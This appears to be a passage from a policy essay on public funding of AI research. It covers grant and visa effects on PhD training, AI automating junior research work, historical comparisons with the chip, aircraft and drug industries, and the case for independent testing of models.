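In 2025 the NIH made about 3,500 fewer grants than its average over the previous decade, while spending nearly as much as usual, because it had begun to pay for some grants in full at the start. A five-year grant of $400,000 a year used to take $400,000 from the first year's budget. Under the new policy it takes $2 million, which used to be enough to start five such grants. Later budgets will have fewer old grants to pay for, so the number of new ones should recover, but too late for students who needed a place in 2025.

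Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine soon after the changes began. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share who expected to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. People may not act on these intentions, but they suggest that unreliable funding can drive researchers away even if the total budget is later restored.

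Visa policy matters at least as much in AI, because 55% of the people who earned American PhDs in fields related to AI software in 2024 were not US residents, according to Stanford HAI. Most foreign graduates who stay in the country start on Optional Practical Training, which lets them work there for a limited time after their studies. Among foreign physics and astronomy PhDs from 2023 and 2024 who stayed, 82% used it, according to the American Institute of Physics. The institute adds that the administration is reportedly considering a $100,000 fee for the programme. An AI company could easily afford that for someone it badly wanted, but it is more than a postdoc earns in their first year. If employers had to pay the fee, it would push foreign graduates towards the richest companies and away from universities.

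Visa problems may already be reducing enrolment. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* lists them among the likely reasons for a 26% fall in the number of master's students in computer science.

### Learning AI without a large cluster

University students typically have only four or so GPUs, so no course can give them much experience of keeping a huge training run going. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a student with four would see one fault about every 17 months.

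Universities may not need to teach students to use huge clusters. A company that runs one has to train its staff on it anyway, and some of what they learn applies only to that company's hardware and software. By Becker's reasoning, companies are most willing to fund this company-specific training. With four GPUs, students can still learn to design a fair comparison, measure how a method changes with scale and notice when a result is too good to be true. Companies still hire hundreds of new AI PhDs, so they presumably value these skills, although they may also use the degree to identify able people.

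The gap is more serious for students who never get a company internship. Some behaviour appears only in large models, and a researcher who has never worked with one may not recognise it. Public computing could give students a few weeks on a large cluster as part of their doctorate, much as MOSIS let students make one real chip.

### If AI does the work of junior researchers

A newer problem is that AI may take over the tasks through which people learn to do research. Students usually start by writing code, running experiments and checking other people's results, and they develop judgement by making mistakes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on automated research suggest that models already do a good deal of this work.

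Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student costs a grant $100,000 a year and does work that would otherwise cost $80,000. The training then costs the public $20,000. If a model can do the same work for $10,000, the training costs $90,000, even though the student learns as much as before. Professors who have to produce results would be tempted to use the model instead of hiring the student. Training would no longer be a cheap by-product of research, and governments that still wanted it would have to pay for it deliberately.

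They would want it only if trained people remained useful. Models may learn to do all of a researcher's work, in which case most research training would lose its economic value. Alternatively, people may direct and check many AI agents. Good judgement would then become more valuable, because choosing the wrong question would waste the work of all those agents. Companies would compete harder for experienced researchers but have less reason to hire the beginners who might become experienced.

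In WashU's *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, a mathematician is optimistic because choosing a problem worth solving takes "mathematical taste", which is hard to automate. The article predates the most impressive results. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, after about six weeks of work. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A computer has checked each step, but mathematicians have not yet had time to understand the proof. They still have to find out why it works and what else its ideas could solve. That takes years of training, though a later model may be able to explain the proof too.

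### A survey of young mathematicians

Young mathematicians are already reconsidering their careers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions and published the results in October 2026. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July, and 9% said it had risen. In the same survey, 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated.

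Many also paid for AI themselves to keep up. DeepTech reports that more than 60% of respondents who used AI for research bought their own subscriptions, and that about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month. That is $2,400 a year, which is what the median OpenAI researcher's AI use would cost in a single day at list prices, although a subscription usually buys more use per dollar than list prices do.

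The survey is a reason to watch these careers closely, but it doesn't show how many people will leave. It began as a questionnaire in one department and spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The main question measured only whether people had become more or less likely to stay, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to quit. Almost everyone answered before the largest AI results of the autumn, so opinion may have worsened since.

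It also doesn't measure the value of training. Mathematicians who leave academia may take jobs in industry, which would give companies more trained people to hire, at least for a while. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes interviews in the summer of 2026 with more than 20 other mathematicians, from new graduate students to prominent professors, and many of them were optimistic.

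### Researchers for public testing and teaching

Even if companies eventually need fewer people, governments and universities will still need experts who don't work for those companies. AI could help a regulator check a company's evidence, but the best model may belong to that company. Universities will also need people to teach future students.

Only nine new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into government in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. If nine joined the same testing body every year and none left, it would take about 11 years to build a technical staff of 100, as many as the UK AI Security Institute already has. Testing bodies can also hire people from companies or people without doctorates, but then they have to compete with company salaries.

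Training more people wouldn't solve this on its own, since most would still go to companies. A government can instead require the students it funds to work for it after they graduate. The American CyberCorps programme has paid for students' cybersecurity degrees since the early 2000s, and in return they work in government for about as long as they received support. A similar programme for AI would guarantee the public some benefit from the training before graduates moved to better-paid jobs. But it only works if the government has jobs for them, and a federal hiring freeze in 2025 left many CyberCorps graduates unable to find one.

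### How training meets the five conditions

The easiest condition to meet is that companies use the results, because they only have to hire the graduates. The main risk is that companies stop hiring beginners.

The cost depends on how many people a government wants to train. If a doctorate cost the public $500,000, a figure invented for illustration, training the 442 new AI PhDs in Stanford HAI's job figures would cost $221 million a year, about 7% of federal non-defence spending on AI R&D. Stanford HAI also counts about 6,000 new American PhDs in all fields related to AI software. Training all of them would cost $3 billion, nearly all of that budget, though other research budgets already support many of them.

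The incentive gap exists, but its size depends on the career. A graduate who expects a very high salary at an AI company has a good reason to train even without public money, and a loan might be enough support. Public money makes more difference for people who will teach, test models or start companies, because more of the benefit of their training goes to others. The study of grant cuts suggests that public money also gives students more freedom than a corporate contract does.

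Access to frontier models is a smaller problem for training than for testing or basic research, because students can learn a great deal from models whose parameters anyone can download. They have more trouble finding professors with recent experience of frontier work, so universities would benefit from letting company researchers teach part-time and letting professors return after a few years in industry.

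Timing is the weakest point. A student who begins a doctorate in 2026 will probably finish in 2031 or later, and nobody knows what work companies will need people to do by then. Skills such as statistics and experimental design should stay useful longer than knowledge of a particular model. Governments that need people sooner could offer one-year fellowships at testing bodies or recruit trained researchers. If many young mathematicians do leave academia, a public testing body could hire some within months.

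## Weak points in the comparison with earlier industries

Supporters of public research in AI often appeal to the history of several industries at once. Haddad (2026), in *Funding the future*, gives a recent version. The American government paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic digital computer, bought most of the early chips and funded the network that became the internet, and Haddad thinks AI is testing whether the country still makes such bets. Set out in steps, the argument is:

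1. Public research mattered in drugs, chips, aerospace and the internet, which companies came to dominate.
2. Frontier AI resembles those industries in the ways that made public research matter.
3. Public research will therefore matter in frontier AI.

The analogy with earlier industries can make its conclusion more likely but can't prove it. Public research could still be useful if the analogy fails, because Nelson and Arrow's case for funding general knowledge doesn't depend on any one industry's history. The premise that companies spend far more than the public sector is too simple for aerospace, where the government still pays for about half of companies' R&D.

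### The government as the first customer

Government purchases, rather than public research, may deserve some of the credit for these industries. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit in 1958 without government funding, according to Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988), and Robert Noyce of Fairchild soon found a practical way to manufacture it. The armed services funded their own attempts to shrink electronics, including the Army's $26 million Micromodule programme, but none produced the integrated circuit.

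Private customers had doubts about integrated circuits. IBM, the largest of these customers, left them out of its new 360 computers. NASA took the risk of choosing them in 1962 for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. The sales figures come from History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, and the figures for government purchases in the first three years are estimates.

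| Year | All integrated circuits sold | Bought by the US government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

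The government bought more chips every year, so its share fell only because commercial sales grew faster. Apollo's computers used about 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. That is $4 million to $6 million of the $111 million the government spent on chips from 1962 to 1965. Most of the spending must have been for missiles and other equipment rather than the more famous Apollo program.

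Early orders mattered because chips became cheaper as companies gained experience. Each time the total number ever produced doubled, the cost of making one fell by 20% to 30%, according to Mowery, in *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software*. At 25%, the cost after k doublings is

c = c₀ × 0.75ᵏ

where c₀ is the starting cost. Suppose a chip costs $50 to make and commercial customers will pay only $10. The cost reaches $10 after about 5.6 doublings, when total output is 48 times as large as at the start. Somebody has to buy the expensive chips in the meantime, and the military was willing to. In the mid and late 1950s it had paid about twice as much per device as private customers did for transistors and similar parts.

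Mowery compares the prospect of military orders to a prize, because it led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on a product the military would want. Research contracts seem to have mattered less. In 1959, new companies such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received 22% of the industry's federal R&D contracts but made 63% of its sales.

Noyce, in *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, estimated that an initial $2 million of government money led to about $100 million of R&D. The $2 million can't be credited with all of this crowding in, because the companies also expected large military orders, which Noyce mentions as the second reason for the technology's progress.

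Public research deserves more credit for computers. The federal government paid for 59% of computer-related R&D at seven large companies, including IBM, from 1949 to 1959, and universities built several of the first machines. Even in chips, public research might have produced the transistor if Bell Labs had failed, since an Army-funded group at Purdue University may have been only six months behind.

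### From a military tanker to the Boeing 707

Aircraft makers also benefited from military orders. Boeing based its 707 airliner closely on the KC-135, a tanker it had developed to refuel Air Force bombers in flight. Douglas had no such tanker when it developed the competing DC-8. By the end of 1960 Douglas had written off $298 million in development costs and production losses, while Boeing had written off $165 million on the 707. Mowery concludes that the tanker programme paid for a major share of the 707's development. The $133 million difference is only a rough measure of that benefit, since the two companies may also have differed in efficiency and accounting.

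The armed services provided nearly three quarters of the money for American aircraft R&D from 1945 to 1982, mostly to get better military aircraft. The 707 is therefore evidence for the value of developing and buying a product, which costs much more than the wind-tunnel research described earlier. As the commercial market grew, technology also began to move from commercial to military aircraft. The Air Force's KC-10 tanker, for example, was a modified DC-10 airliner.

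### What the government buys from AI companies

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $200 million in a little over a day (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026).

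These four contracts are only part of what the government buys, and Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) finds significant growth in federal AI contracts. Still, the government is a minor customer compared with what it was in the early chip market. It also doesn't have to pay extra to get companies to supply it. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their models for $1.

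The companies do care about their relationship with the government. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how closely they work with the military. In September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But the power to restrict a company's sales gives a government a different kind of influence from buying most of the company's products.

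If the government influenced chips and aircraft mostly through its purchases, those industries are weak evidence that modest research funding will shape frontier AI. Drugs are a better precedent, because companies filed more patents on topics that happened to receive extra NIH grants. Public insurance pays for many American prescriptions, but that can't explain the additional patents on those topics.

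### Programmes that failed

Histories of public research usually concentrate on successes like GPS and the internet. A less famous case is the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme, which the Pentagon started in 1980. Military chips were then ten or more years behind commercial ones, because manufacturers preferred to design for the much larger commercial market. The Pentagon planned to pay companies to develop two generations of fast military chips and to get them into weapons quickly.

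GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that the expected cost of the Pentagon's chip program had risen from $339 million to $781 million (GAO 1985). Most of the increase was for subsidies to help contractors make the chips and to persuade weapons designers to use them. By December 1984 the six contractors had produced only about half of the 29 planned types of chip, mostly in small numbers. More than a dozen other companies were developing similar chips with their own money. GAO advised the Pentagon not to approve another $62.2 million in subsidies for weapons designers, but records that the Pentagon did not follow this advice.

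The Pentagon's VHSIC chip programme ended in 1990 after spending about $918 million. According to Slomovic, only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving the new chips as of 1988. The Defense Advisory Group on Electron Devices wrote that the programme had absorbed virtually all of the Pentagon's silicon research in the 1980s.

The VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990) naturally takes a more favourable view of the office's own programme, and it makes one strong point. The programme created VHDL, a language for describing chip designs that became an industry standard and that engineers still use. VHDL helped chip designers generally, including those with no interest in military chips.

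DARPA had more success with chips in the same period. Its programme paid for MOSIS and for the university research that led to RISC processors, according to DARPA's *Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI)*. This is the agency's own account, but RISC processors now run most mobile phones. DARPA mainly supported designs and services that many people could use, while most VHSIC money went to specific products. That may explain the different results, although two programmes are too few to prove it.

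The Pentagon's two attempts to spread a programming language allow a closer comparison. The Pentagon required the computers it bought for general use to support COBOL, a business language, and it was such a large customer for custom software that COBOL spread widely. In 1984 it introduced Ada for all defence software and hoped commercial developers would adopt it too, but few did. The Pentagon used its purchasing power both times, but by the 1980s it was a much smaller part of the market. GOSIP failed in a similar way, and the government's share of the AI market gives it even less influence.

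### Why a list of successes isn't enough

Suppose a government spends $1 billion on each of 100 programmes, and ten succeed. If each success is worth $20 billion, the government gets $200 billion for the $100 billion it spent. If each is worth $5 billion, it loses half its money. In both cases, a history covering only the ten successes would describe excellent investments.

A few failures don't settle the question either. Settling it requires studies that include the money that produced nothing. The studies of NIH windfalls and federal budgets described earlier do this, and they are the best support for the first premise, but they mainly cover medicine and space. The evidence for wind tunnels, consortia and standards comes mostly from individual cases, and the agencies involved wrote or commissioned many of the accounts.

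### Mazzucato and her critics

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments, besides correcting market failures, were the leading risk-takers in new technologies, and that private investors arrived once the greatest uncertainty had passed. Her best-known example is the iPhone, whose touchscreen, GPS, internet connection and voice assistant all drew on publicly funded work. She accepts that many public investments fail, and argues that taxpayers should therefore own a share of the ones that succeed.

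Economic historian Deirdre McCloskey and political scientist Alberto Mingardi reply to Mazzucato in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). They argue that public money somewhere in a product's history doesn't make the state its creator. The military did not fund GPS to help people find restaurants, and companies had to discover what customers wanted and would pay for. They also object that Mazzucato gives too little attention to what taxpayers would otherwise have done with the money.

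The history of flight illustrates the risk of giving the state too much credit. In 1898 the War Department gave Samuel Langley $50,000 to develop a piloted aircraft. His final attempt crashed in December 1903, nine days before the Wright brothers flew an aircraft they had paid for themselves. Nintil's blog post *Is war necessary for economic growth?* points out that if Langley had succeeded, it would be easy to claim that the government had invented the aeroplane.

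Mazzucato is right that governments have taken risks that companies refused. NASA and the Air Force took a risk on integrated circuits when IBM would not. Slomovic also cites a survey of private laboratories in which three quarters of projects had at least an 80% chance of success when they began. But McCloskey and Mingardi are right that taking a risk first doesn't show that nobody else would have taken it later. Public money can also create a technology that earns most of its profit for a company in another country, as happened with ASML.

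Their dispute matters less for AI, where the state is clearly not the leading risk-taker now. Jenn Gustetic, a former NASA official, tells Haddad that private investors are much less willing to pay to reduce technical risk than to reduce product or business risk. That may be true in general, but AI investors are an exception. Fortune reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A government that wants to add something should look for work that companies avoid because they can't profit from it, rather than because it is risky.

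### Slow results and fast forecasts

Public research has often taken decades to pay off. A 2019 study for NIST, which Haddad cites, estimated that GPS had brought American companies $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s, about 90% of it after 2010. New drugs also often take decades.

Some forecasters think AI will change too quickly for the comparison with earlier industries to hold. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The project's forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

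*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves quickly. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). But in November 2026, The News International reported that the laboratory's chief had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

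A simple calculation shows how much depends on this disagreement. If AI progress has a chance p each year of making a piece of work useless, then work that takes L years to produce results has a chance of

(1 − p)ᴸ

of still being useful when they arrive. The table uses 50% a year for the fast forecast, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and an invented 5% for the slow one. The delays are also only illustrative.

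| Public work | Delay | Chance of still being useful, slow forecast | Chance of still being useful, fast forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | 3 months | 99% | 84% |
| Writing a new common test | 1 year | 95% | 50% |
| Building a computing cluster | 2 years | 90% | 25% |
| Training a doctoral student | 5 years | 77% | 3% |
| Basic research with a long delay | 10 years | 60% | 0.1% |

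Public research has time to be useful in every role if the slow forecast is right. If the fast one is right, a government should concentrate on testing, measurement and joint research on urgent problems such as security. It could also rent computers instead of building clusters, and hire experienced people instead of waiting for new graduates.

The last column is probably too pessimistic about basic research. Some earlier results would still be useful once AI beats human experts, and AI might put some of them to use much faster. DeepMind's protein model was trained on roughly 200,000 structures that scientists had measured over decades, and then helped predict more than 200 million in about a year. AI companies also adopt some methods within months, so not all basic research has a ten-year delay.

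Work that produces results within a year is useful whichever forecast is right, which is a good reason for a government to fund it first. But even the AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that AI will not beat experts at virtually everything before 2028, and its forecasts have changed sharply within a year. Cancelling long-term research and training because of the fast forecast would be a serious mistake if that forecast turned out to be wrong.

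### Studying something a company owns

For research on the newest models, the most important difference between AI and the earlier industries is that a company controls access to what researchers want to study. The model may also be out of date by the time they finish, whereas a protein stays the same.

Governments have opened up company technology before, so the difference is not absolute. AT&T owned the transistor patents, but from 1949 it faced a federal lawsuit over its market power, which made it reluctant to charge high prices for licences. In 1951 Bell Labs taught the technology to 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. After a settlement in 1956, AT&T licensed its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates.

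The military later required chip suppliers to share their designs with a second manufacturer so that it would not depend on a single company. Outsiders learned about these technologies partly because the government used its bargaining power.

Governments can also restrict access. Bell Labs told the military about the transistor only a week before announcing it publicly, because it feared the military would classify the invention.

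A law is more likely than a purchasing contract to open up AI models, since the companies can afford to lose the government's business. The law would need to be written more carefully than the AT&T settlement, because a model's parameters could help criminals as well as researchers, and nobody can take them back once they are public. Letting approved researchers examine a model on the company's own computers would be safer, though the company might then learn what the researchers were looking for.

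### Which objections affect which public roles

The doubt about selected successes affects every public role, but the other objections are narrower.

| Objection | Most affected | Least affected |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases did much of the work | Research funding in chips and aircraft | Drug research, measurement, independent testing |
| The examples are chosen for success | Shared facilities, consortia, standards | Drug research, where the studies include failures |
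| Results arrive too late | Doctoral training, slow basic research, new clusters | Testing, measurement |
| Companies own the models | Testing before release, research on the newest models | Training, theory, standards for connecting products |

Government purchases also explain part of public research's record in training people. In the 1950s the military paid for the software of SAGE, an air-defence network. Mowery describes the project as a kind of university for hundreds of programmers, many of whom later worked elsewhere in the industry. AI companies now train their own staff on projects larger than anything the government buys.

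The case for independent testing depends least on the history of earlier industries. A company has the same reason to avoid an embarrassing comparison whether or not the government was once its largest customer, and a tester can be useful without discovering anything new.
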